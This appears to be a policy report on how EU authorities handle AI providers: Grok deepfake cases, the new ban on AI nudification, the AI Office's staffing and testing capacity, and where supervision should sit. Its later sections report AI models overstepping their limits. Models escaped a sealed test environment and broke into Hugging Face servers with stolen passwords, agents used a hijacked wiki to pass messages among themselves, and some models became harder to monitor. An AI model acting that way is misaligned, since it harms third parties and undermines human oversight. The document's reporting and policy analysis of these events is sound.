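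**Brussels.** The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok, and opened a DSA case on 26 January. The main question is whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it built Grok's functions into the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system" that X had to assess, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. The meaning of "related system" also matters for whether ChatGPT's designation covers its conversations, so a decision on Grok would help to settle that question.

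On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case began, Vergnolle still treated it as undecided. That is a long wait for the people in the pictures, but it is not unusual for the Commission, whose first DSA decision against X took two years and ended in a €120 million fine in December 2025. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved a plan from X in July. The plan presumably concerns the breaches in that first decision, because the Commission has not yet found a breach over Grok.

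X changed its behaviour, but it is unclear who caused the change. Jaruszewski (2026) reported on 7 January, in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, that Grok was still making the images. The company restricted image generation later that month, after the French step and the order to keep documents but before the Commission opened its case. The British regulator Ofcom had also opened an investigation.

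The restrictions were also only partly effective. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) cites a finding by the magazine Wired that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still available on Grok.com in June, while guides to getting around the limits circulated openly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing. That figure covers several countries, and the combined risk may have put more pressure on the company than any one authority did.

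Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, began investigating X in September 2026. The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026) describes it as a case about age checks and parental controls, not Grok.

### The new ban

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not mention such images. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the ban came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments and included it in its negotiating position in March 2026. The European Parliament added its own version at the same time.

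The European Union's 2026 amending regulation contains two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers systems that make, without explicit consent, realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

A company breaks the law by marketing a system made for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system in order to make the material. Editing a picture without exposing more of the body does not count, and neither do cartoons.

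Cases will depend on the meaning of "reasonable". Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and letting people report abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A company can therefore comply by changing the model or by putting filters around it, though filters would leave the model's underlying ability in place.

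Only the AI Office can enforce the ban against Grok, whether people use it inside X or on its own website, because the model and the product come from the same corporate group. The ban does not apply to the images of January 2026, which still fall under the DSA, the GDPR and criminal law. If the abuse continues, X and xAI could face proceedings under the ban and all of these laws. The recitals require authorities to take account of final penalties for the same conduct and restate the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence.

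Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. That is a fair complaint about Grok, but it is less convincing for small websites, because the DSA's risk rules apply only to very large services. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had drawn 6.3 million EU visits in October.

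In a separate test, none of ten sites refused an AI-generated photograph because of its content, and six produced a nude image from it for free. The test harmed no one because the person pictured did not exist, but it can't prove a breach, because the law protects identifiable people. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes those sites a matter for national authorities.

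The operators of nudification apps may be as hard to reach as DeepSeek was. The Commission seems to have drawn the same conclusion as Berlin, because on the ban's first day it sent DSA information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says it asked how they keep such apps from spreading. Unlike Berlin's commissioner, the Commission can fine them for handling that risk badly. According to the press release, victims can also go directly to court, and draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

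### The two records side by side

The table measures DeepSeek from 20 January 2025 and Grok's images from 1 January 2026.

| Chatbot and authority | Legal ground | Days to first formal step | Result by December 2026 | Service still reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: Italian data protection authority | GDPR | 8 (questions), 10 (order) | Order not known to be lifted; no known fine | Website yes; app left the Italian stores |
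| DeepSeek: Italian competition authority | Consumer law | 147 | Binding promise of clearer warnings | Yes |
| DeepSeek: Berlin data protection authority | GDPR, then a DSA notice | 106 (request), 158 (notice) | No known removal | Yes |
| DeepSeek: Czech cybersecurity agency and government | National security rules | 170 | Ban for state bodies | Yes, for everyone else |
| Grok images: Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | 1 | Case with investigating judges | Yes |
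| Grok images: European Commission | DSA | 7 (order to keep documents), 25 (case) | Undecided | Yes |
| Grok images: Irish data protection authority | GDPR | 47 | No known decision | Yes |
| Grok Bot training data: Irish data protection authority | GDPR | Not comparable | X suspended the training | Yes |
| Grok images: AI Office | AI Act ban | 335 (ban takes effect) | No known case | Yes |

The authorities that moved first could use a general law that already applied, without anyone's permission. Culture also mattered, since the Garante and the Berlin commissioner enforced the same regulation against the same company, but the Garante issued an order within ten days while the Berlin commissioner took more than three months to send a request. The Garante had handled a very similar case two years earlier and knew what to do. The Paris prosecutors were quick partly because they already had a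 file on X.

The clearest changes came from the two authorities that negotiated, the Italian competition authority and the Irish DPC, not from those that acted fastest. Both asked for things the companies could give up without damaging their main product. No authority got Grok's image tool removed through negotiation. The fast authorities asked for more and met more resistance, so it would be unfair to conclude from these cases that negotiating works better than issuing orders.

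Only the DPC affected what goes into a model, through talks that decided which data X could use for training. The Italian competition authority changed the text around a chatbot, and the Berlin commissioner tried to change where people could download it. French judges have powers over executives and evidence that no regulator can use in the same way, but a conviction would not by itself change the software. The AI Office can examine the models and enforce the new ban, but it has not publicly done either with Grok.

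### What nobody investigated

No national authority is publicly known to have acted on the risk that DeepSeek or Grok might help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon, or might escape its maker's control. The Commission counts damage to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, so the Grok images could be one of them. But undressing people in photographs doesn't require a frontier model, since the small websites do it without one.

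Authorities had some reason to ask what the models could help users do. Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Cisco reported that it had complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried, some of them about cybercrime. In July 2025, researchers at rival companies criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without publishing safety tests. The Czech warning came closest to addressing that question, since a cybersecurity agency issued it, but it concerned what the Chinese state might learn from users' data.

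The authorities said nothing about the model's hacking skills more because of the law than because they lacked courage. A data protection authority that tested those skills would have had no power to act on the result. In January 2025 it also had no better-placed authority to send the result to, because the AI Act's rules on models did not yet apply. The AI Office can now demand evidence from model makers, but DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to make R1 comply because the model came out before August 2025.

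## Who has the staff to test a frontier model?

The European Union has one public team whose main job is to check how the makers of frontier models control their risks. It is part of the AI Office and had 36 people in July 2026. National market surveillance authorities are hiring people to supervise AI systems, which is different work. The national bodies with the most relevant skills, such as cybersecurity agencies, mostly have no part in enforcing the AI Act.

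### What a test requires

If the AI Office wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network, evaluators build a copy of such a network with known weaknesses, connect the model to ordinary hacking tools and let it try many times, because it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. They compare the results with what a human specialist can do. They also vary the instructions and tools, since a poor set-up makes a model look safer than it is. They learn little about the model's ability if it refuses, so they often need a version without the usual refusals, which normally only the provider can supply.

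Long tests use a lot of computing power. The Commission's July rules allow access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, so much of the work can run on the provider's own machines. Anyone can download the weights of a model such as DeepSeek's R1, but the AI Office would need its own powerful computers, or a contractor's, to test it without the company's help.

Testers cannot find out whether a model helps people make weapons by asking a volunteer to make one. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), a contractor's announcement, describes the alternative, in which specialists first work out how an attacker might proceed and at what point a model's help would matter. They then build tests for those scenarios and try to get past the model's safeguards. Biologists and chemists have to judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory, because a computer scientist could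 easily mistake a confident wrong answer for a dangerous one.

The results also need protection, because the log of a successful test may contain a working attack. A copy of a frontier model's weights would be worth stealing too.

Lawyers then have to connect the result to a duty. Article 55 requires the provider of a model that can hack to assess and reduce the risk, but does not forbid the model, so the Commission must show that the provider's own work fell short and be ready to defend that finding in court. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible. Even with one, an official would need experience of running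 such tests to argue that a provider had stopped too early.

Testing also takes more work as models improve. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish without human help has been doubling over months, not years. Evaluators therefore have to keep building longer and harder tests.

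### Counting the testers

The AI Office has grown quickly. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

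Other counts of the safety unit are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people for July, and a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) gives about 40 for September. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, which leaves roughly 35 for regulation and compliance.

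The reports of new staff are harder to reconcile. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July of 38 new people, and WSOC-TV's version of the story calls them additional staff who "will begin monitoring AI companies". Politis describes about 40 contract posts that the Commission expects to become available during 2027. If both refer to the same recruitment, most of the new team's posts were still vacant when the enforcement powers began. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan for 53 more staff, but links it to centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, so many of those people may never test a frontier model.

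Ireland's national coordinating authority was still at the planning stage in October 2025, when the enterprise department awarded a consultancy contract for setting it up, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Provision of Consultancy on Implementation plan*. Nelson (2024) estimated in *Assessing the EU's Digital Services Coordinators on Resourcing and Readiness* that Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, had about 130 staff.

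The table leaves out Italy's ACN, the Dutch authorities and Ireland's planned National AI Office because no reliable count of their AI posts was available.

| Body | Staff or posts | Technical staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all units | Over 140 | Not stated | 2026, before August | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 | Most of the unit | July 2026 | Stan; Pisonero Hernández for the technical share |
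| AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71, including the row above | Not stated | July 2026 | Politis |
| New posts in the same two units | About 40, vacant | Not stated | Expected in 2027 | Politis |
| Bundesnetzagentur, AI work | 43, planned | Not stated | 2026 | German government |
| AESIA, Spain, all tasks | About 30 | Not stated | 2025 | AESIA |
| Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland, all tasks | About 130, estimate | Not stated | May 2024 | Nelson |
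| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 | About 90 | August 2025 | Transformer |

Counts of "technical staff" are the closest available measure of how many people can test models, but they overstate the number. They include software engineers who keep the computers running, and a cybersecurity expert can't necessarily judge a model's answer about biological viruses.

Even on that measure, the British institute had more than twice as many specialists in 2025 as the AI Office had in 2026. It also started with more money. Transformer cites figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, that put the institute's initial funding at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46.5 million. The two bodies are not fully comparable, because the institute has no law to enforce and can put its people on research, while the AI Office must enforce a law, write guidance, answer complaints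 and now supervise chatbots.

If eight companies make frontier models, the unit's 36 people amount to four or five for each company, and they have to cover cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. They could check a sample of a company's own tests, but could hardly repeat them all. In an open letter described by Uuk, three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing use and evaluation results.

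There is no agreement on how many staff would be enough. In 2024 Voss asked for more than 200 people to implement the Act, and a Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two units would have about 111 if they filled every post expected in 2027 and lost nobody.

Given their budgets, the coordinators are unlikely to be able to help much. Nelson found that funding for the German, Spanish and Italian regulators had risen by 12%, 4% and 8% over their previous five funding cycles. If a cycle is a year, all three budgets probably fell after inflation. Ireland spent much more, at €1.46 per inhabitant, but that money went to a media regulator that has large platforms to supervise.

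### A duty without a number

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources, including permanent staff who together understand AI technology and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. The list does not include biology, chemistry or the testing of frontier models, which makes sense for authorities that supervise products.

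States must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The AI Board can then make recommendations. Beyond that, the Commission's main remedy is an infringement case, which would be hard to win unless the shortage was extreme, because a court would struggle to decide that 30 officials are adequate but 20 are not. By contrast, when the Commission pursued states under the Digital Services Act, it could point to a missing authority or a missing power to fine.

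The AI Office had no equivalent guarantee until July 2026, when the amending regulation added Article 64(3). In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the article makes the guarantee of adequate resources subject to the yearly budget procedure, so the European Parliament and the Council may still give the office less than it needs. The Commission cannot bring an infringement case against itself, which leaves only political pressure, such as Voss's complaint in the autumn of 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, or the parliamentary question that prompted Virkkunen's figures.

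Under Article 75a(1), the AI Office can make the provider of an AI system in its exclusive remit pay the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff, if it finds that the provider has broken the rules. The provision covers only AI systems, not the models underneath them. The office could therefore recover the cost of a case about a chatbot that hides that it is a machine, but it would have to fund a far more expensive evaluation of the underlying model from its ordinary budget. This looks like an accident of drafting, since the legislature borrowed the rule from product-safety law, but it gives the office a small financial reason to prefer the easier cases.

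### Specialists in other public bodies

*France's Implementation Status*, a guide by the compliance company Glacis, lists INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security that France set up in early 2025. INESIA has no inspectors of its own. It is a partnership of existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of government data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms. These bodies are a good mix for testing, but most of their staff already have other work.

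France was the first EU member state to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is also a member, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Members develop shared evaluation methods, which would save a small team from inventing every test, but membership doesn't entitle them to another country's confidential results.

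France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its German counterpart, BSI, know how real attackers work. Their specialists could help judge whether an attack devised by a model would succeed against a hospital or a power company. The two agencies published joint advice in 2024 on the safe use of AI programming assistants, but this is not evidence that either can test for loss of control. Both also serve governments that may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret for a while.

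The AI Office can bring in outside experts in three ways. In a case about an AI system, it can appoint investigators whom a national authority agrees to lend. For a model, Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate on its behalf, which could include a researcher from Inria or a university. It can also contract out the work. An expert from a public institute must still be independent of the company, and a French institute examining the French company Mistral would face questions about its independence even if its work was excellent.

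The Commission wants something more permanent. In its action plan, it acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, and promises to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. This capacity would have to cover cybersecurity, could extend to biology, and would build on know-how in the member states. But it would both evaluate providers' models to help them comply with the code of practice and inform the AI Office's supervision of the same providers. If the providers paid for the evaluations, the evaluators would depend on companies whose failures they were supposed to report.

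Under the same plan, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are due to have a secure testing platform running by the end of 2026. The platform adds little to supervision, because it is meant to test how well AI can defend networks, and the plan expressly excludes testing models for compliance with the AI Act. ENISA may still be useful to the AI Office, because Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the office.

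### Pay, passports and slow hiring

Transformer found that recent job advertisements for the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, taxed at very low rates. These are good salaries in most of Europe, but leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars. EU pay scales are rigid, while the UK institute can pay more than the usual civil service rate.

Higher pay would help, but the evidence suggests that low pay isn't the whole problem. The AI Office's safety unit attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute, presumably none of them for the money. But at least two members of the AI Office moved to the UK institute in 2025. That institute is also a public body, so European governments are competing with one another as well as with Silicon Valley.

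The AI Office has fewer candidates to choose from because its staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. Relaxing the EU rule for a few dozen evaluators would be cheaper than matching private salaries, although officials would have to vet people who might see unreleased models and their weights.

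Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The worst case was the post of lead scientific adviser at the office. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, had argued against filling it with an internal official, because a weak appointment would put off other scientists. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had chosen Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, for what seems to be the same post under the title of chief scientific adviser. He was a good choice on paper, but the appointment took between nine and 19 months, and a company can release several models in that time.

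The 40 or so posts expected in 2027 are contract positions, which may be quicker to fill than permanent ones. But a recital in the amending regulation calls for permanent staff, with good reason, because evaluators who leave after a few years take with them their knowledge of how a particular company's earlier models behaved.

### Buying the expertise

Contractors already do much of the technical work. In 2025 the AI Office prepared a €9.08 million tender in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover the risks of weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social harms. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the weapons lot in February 2026 with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Over three years they are to build scenarios and tests, examine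 frontier models and brief the Commission regularly. Technopolis Group announced its work on the social risks that same week in February, in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

Contracting outside evaluators is faster, at least once the contract is in place. SecureBio (2026) reports that it already had an American government contract for similar evaluations, so the AI Office did not have to wait for it to learn the subject. The European citizenship rule for staff also does not keep foreign organisations out of a consortium.

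The sums are small, however. If the six lots were equal and each ran for three years, each would receive about €500,000 a year, enough to pay a handful of specialists. The AI Office also needs staff who can judge the contractors' work. If it relied on FAR.AI for every judgement about biological weapons, it would have nobody else to consult when FAR.AI and a model's maker disagreed.

The contractors who test frontier models may also work for the companies they examine, because few organisations can do this testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators need. Another workshop, in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, who get long-term, employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents. According to the Commission's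 *Call for participants*, the topics include cooling-off periods, rotation, and the grounds on which a company may redact a report. Hungary has gone further by proposing EU safety teams inside the companies, though it is not obvious where the EU would find the staff.

### What the scientific panel can add

The panel's 60 independent experts are the AI Office's quickest source of advice, and the office can appoint them to evaluate models under Article 92. The panel had held its first meeting by July 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

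The panel's 60 experts know different subjects and do panel work alongside their own jobs, so they add less capacity than 60 full-time testers would. They are best suited to questions that take days, such as whether a company's test was hard enough or whether an alarming result might be a mistake. Running a cyber evaluation for weeks on a provider's servers needs a team that includes engineers and has secure computers. No Article 92 evaluation was publicly known by early December 2026, so nobody outside the Commission could yet judge how well panel members, contractors and officials work together on one model.

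## Should supervision sit in Brussels, in one member state or in an independent EU agency?

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models because the legislature gave it that role in 2024. The legislature could instead have let the country where a company has its European base supervise that company for the whole EU, as happens in data protection, or given the work to an EU agency outside the Commission. Each design has a real weakness. Ireland has been slow to handle data protection cases against large technology companies, the Commission is exposed to trade disputes, and an agency takes years to set up.

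### The case for a national supervisor

To judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, a supervisor needs to know what real attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Commission has no intelligence service of its own, and because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, national services tell Brussels only what they choose to. A national supervisor could work with its own country's services every day. The more common argument for national supervision, that national officials are closer to citizens, is weaker because a dangerous model can harm people in any member state.

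Some governments have defended national control before. When the EU negotiated the Digital Services Act (DSA), Ireland and several other small countries with large technology sectors wanted a company's home country to supervise it, while France wanted more power for the countries where its users live. The compromise gave the Commission supervision of the very large services. No government is publicly known to have asked for control of general-purpose models during the 2026 talks on amending the AI Act.

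The argument from secrecy favours countries with large intelligence services, such as France and Germany. But if the AI Act had copied the lead-authority rule from the GDPR, most of the work would have gone to Ireland, whose services are small:

| Company | Main EU base | Likely lead country |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dublin | Ireland |
| Anthropic | Dublin | Ireland |
| Google | Dublin | Ireland |
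| Meta | Dublin | Ireland |
| xAI | X is in Dublin; xAI's own position is unclear | Ireland for Grok inside X, uncertain otherwise |
| Mistral | Paris | France |

Under a copied rule, Ireland's enterprise minister, whose job includes attracting investment, could have been supervising four or five of the six companies.

Under the GDPR, a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it decides how the company uses data and has the power to carry out those decisions. In January 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million itself because it found that Google's Irish company did not yet make those decisions for Android accounts. The European Data Protection Board confirmed this strict reading in February 2024.

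Engineers and executives in California, not staff in Dublin, decide how to train GPT and Claude. If the AI Act had used the strict test of where decisions about training are made, most American developers might have had no lead authority, and 27 countries could each have opened a case about the same model. The Irish authority did accept OpenAI's subsidiary as its main establishment for data protection, so regulators may be more lenient in practice than the test suggests. The legislature could also have assigned supervision by the address of a company's legal representative, as the DSA does for companies with no EU establishment. That rule would be clear, but it would let a company choose its supervisor by choosing where to appoint a representative.

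### Ireland's record

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority for most of the largest American technology companies. In September 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the 164 major cross-border cases that had gone to the DPC were unresolved. The DPC disputed the group's account.

Under the GDPR, a lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and cannot agree with it, the Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. In three large cases against Meta's companies, the Board made the result much tougher:

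| Case | What the DPC had drafted | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information, 2021 | Fine of €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Legal basis for advertising on Facebook and Instagram, January 2023 | Acceptance of Meta's legal argument; fine of €28–36 million for Facebook | Rejection of the argument; €390 million for the two services |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States, May 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

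The complainants in the advertising case filed on the day the GDPR took effect and waited more than four and a half years for a decision.

Defenders of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can fairly point out that it has imposed more than €4 billion in fines, more than any other EU data protection authority, and that it became stricter over time. No other authority objected to its €310 million fine against LinkedIn in 2024 or its €530 million fine against TikTok in 2025. It had collected only about €20 million by late 2024, because an Irish court must confirm each fine and companies usually appeal. A lead authority in another member state would also face appeals.

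The Board's corrections also show that other countries can restrain a lenient lead authority. This works tolerably for fines, which an authority can raise before the decision is final, but it would work badly for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. By the time 26 other authorities had objected and the Board had voted, the company might have released two newer models.

The EU has tried to speed up such cases with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. It normally gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The lead must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues so that they can raise disagreements at the start. These rules should help data protection, but 15 months is a long time for an AI model, and 27 months is longer than most models stay on the market.

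Supporters of national supervision can fairly point out that the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case about a model.

### What governments bargained for in 2026

The talks over the 2026 amending regulation concerned AI systems, not the models underneath them, but they show which work governments wanted to keep. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed centralising oversight of "a large number of AI systems" in the AI Office and presented this as a simplification for companies.

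The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. That is hard to accept for this part of the proposal, because leaving the systems with national authorities was an obvious option. The Commission did estimate the cost. It expected the AI Office to need 53 posts, 15 of them filled by existing staff, and member states to save money because they would no longer supervise those systems.

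In March 2026 the member states' governments in the Council agreed to the transfer but asked for exceptions covering law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. The final law contains all four, though with the drafting problem described earlier. One round of talks between the Council and the European Parliament collapsed in the spring (The EU AI Act Newsletter, "Trilogue Breakdown"). By 20 May the two sides had a deal that strengthened the AI Office's enforcement powers, The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported.

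Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The same text postponed the high-risk rules and banned sexual deepfakes, so the vote does not measure support for centralisation.

Governments therefore kept supervision of the AI systems used by their own police, judges and border guards, and of those used by banks, which already have supervisors. They let Brussels supervise the chatbots of large foreign companies. This was probably an easy concession, since cases against such companies are expensive and a national authority that lost one would be blamed.

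The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026. They asked the legislature to define the AI Office's new competence clearly and to leave the Supervisor in charge of AI used by EU institutions. Otherwise, supervision could have lacked independence, with part of the Commission supervising the Commission's own chatbots. They also wanted data protection authorities involved in the AI Office's planned sandbox.

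### The AI Office's first four months

The main argument for Brussels is scale. A company trains one model and sells it in 27 countries, so one team can test it once and negotiate with its maker on behalf of the whole market. The Commission also has long experience of competition cases against companies with very large legal budgets. Many supporters of strict frontier rules accept this design and object only that the office doesn't enforce the rules strictly enough. In the open letter that Uuk describes, signatories including two members of the European Parliament and the researcher Stuart Russell ask EU leaders to back every step available to the Commission, up to fining companies and removing models from the market.

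The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises an analysis by Farrell, who argues for combining the technical expertise of the United Kingdom's approach with the EU's regulatory power, because companies' goodwill lasts only as long as they find it convenient.

The AI Office had a difficult start. On 21 July 2026, twelve days before its enforcement powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, the models found previously unknown software flaws and used them, along with stolen passwords, to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

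| Date in 2026 | Step by the Commission |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials confirm talks with both companies |
| 24 August | First formal requests for information to model makers |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents |
| By 14 October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| By 24 November | Further questions to both |
| 4 December | Press report that formal investigations are planned |

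The Commission sent the August requests 22 days after the powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that only some makers of the most advanced models received them, because the Commission had already been in close contact with certain companies. Henna Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model after release. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

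The requests were mild in form. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in the EU, notes that the AI Office called them a "simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. This is useful evidence of how the office usually works, though his firm's clients may influence his view.

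The AI Office took a firmer line in October. It judged the documents that both companies had voluntarily handed over about the incidents to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. By late November the Commission was also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. No national authority is publicly known to have raised this question with a model maker.

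On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an investigation by 6 December.

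Four months from first powers to a planned investigation is slower than the ten days Italy's data protection authority took to stop ChatGPT in 2023, but faster than Ireland's large GDPR cases. Ireland is the fairer comparison because the hard part of this case is establishing what happened inside two laboratories, which an emergency order would not have done.

### Who told Brussels about Hugging Face?

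Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. Foo quotes one in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* as saying that both providers had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The officials were in a position to know, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office, so the complaint was probably wrong about the order of events. It may still accurately describe how the news reached Parliament and the public, and the officials did not say whether the warning came days or hours before the blog post.

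The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's other incidents. Its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Eleven days later Euractiv still wrote that the company had not reported the wiki. The spokesperson's confirmation is stronger evidence, though OpenAI may have filed the report only after the researchers published their findings.

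In a third case, independent researchers wrote that OpenAI agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission knew of the case by mid-September but had received no formal report.

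Companies have some room to decide what to report because Article 55 leaves the threshold for a "serious incident" vague. The code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. An agent that takes over an abandoned website without stealing anything fits neither category well. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

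Moving supervision to Dublin or to a new agency would not by itself have revealed the wiki sooner, because either supervisor would have depended on the same reports from the same company. National cybersecurity agencies might do better because victims report to them, but the owner of a dormant wiki is unlikely to notice a break-in. Outside researchers found two of the three OpenAI cases, so protecting them matters as much as the choice of supervisor. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The draft regulation covers cases about AI systems, but people who report on models need the same protection.

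### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The planned investigations depend on how far the AI Act's exemption for research and testing reaches. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters did not anticipate a model that starts in a sealed environment and then breaks into a real company's systems.

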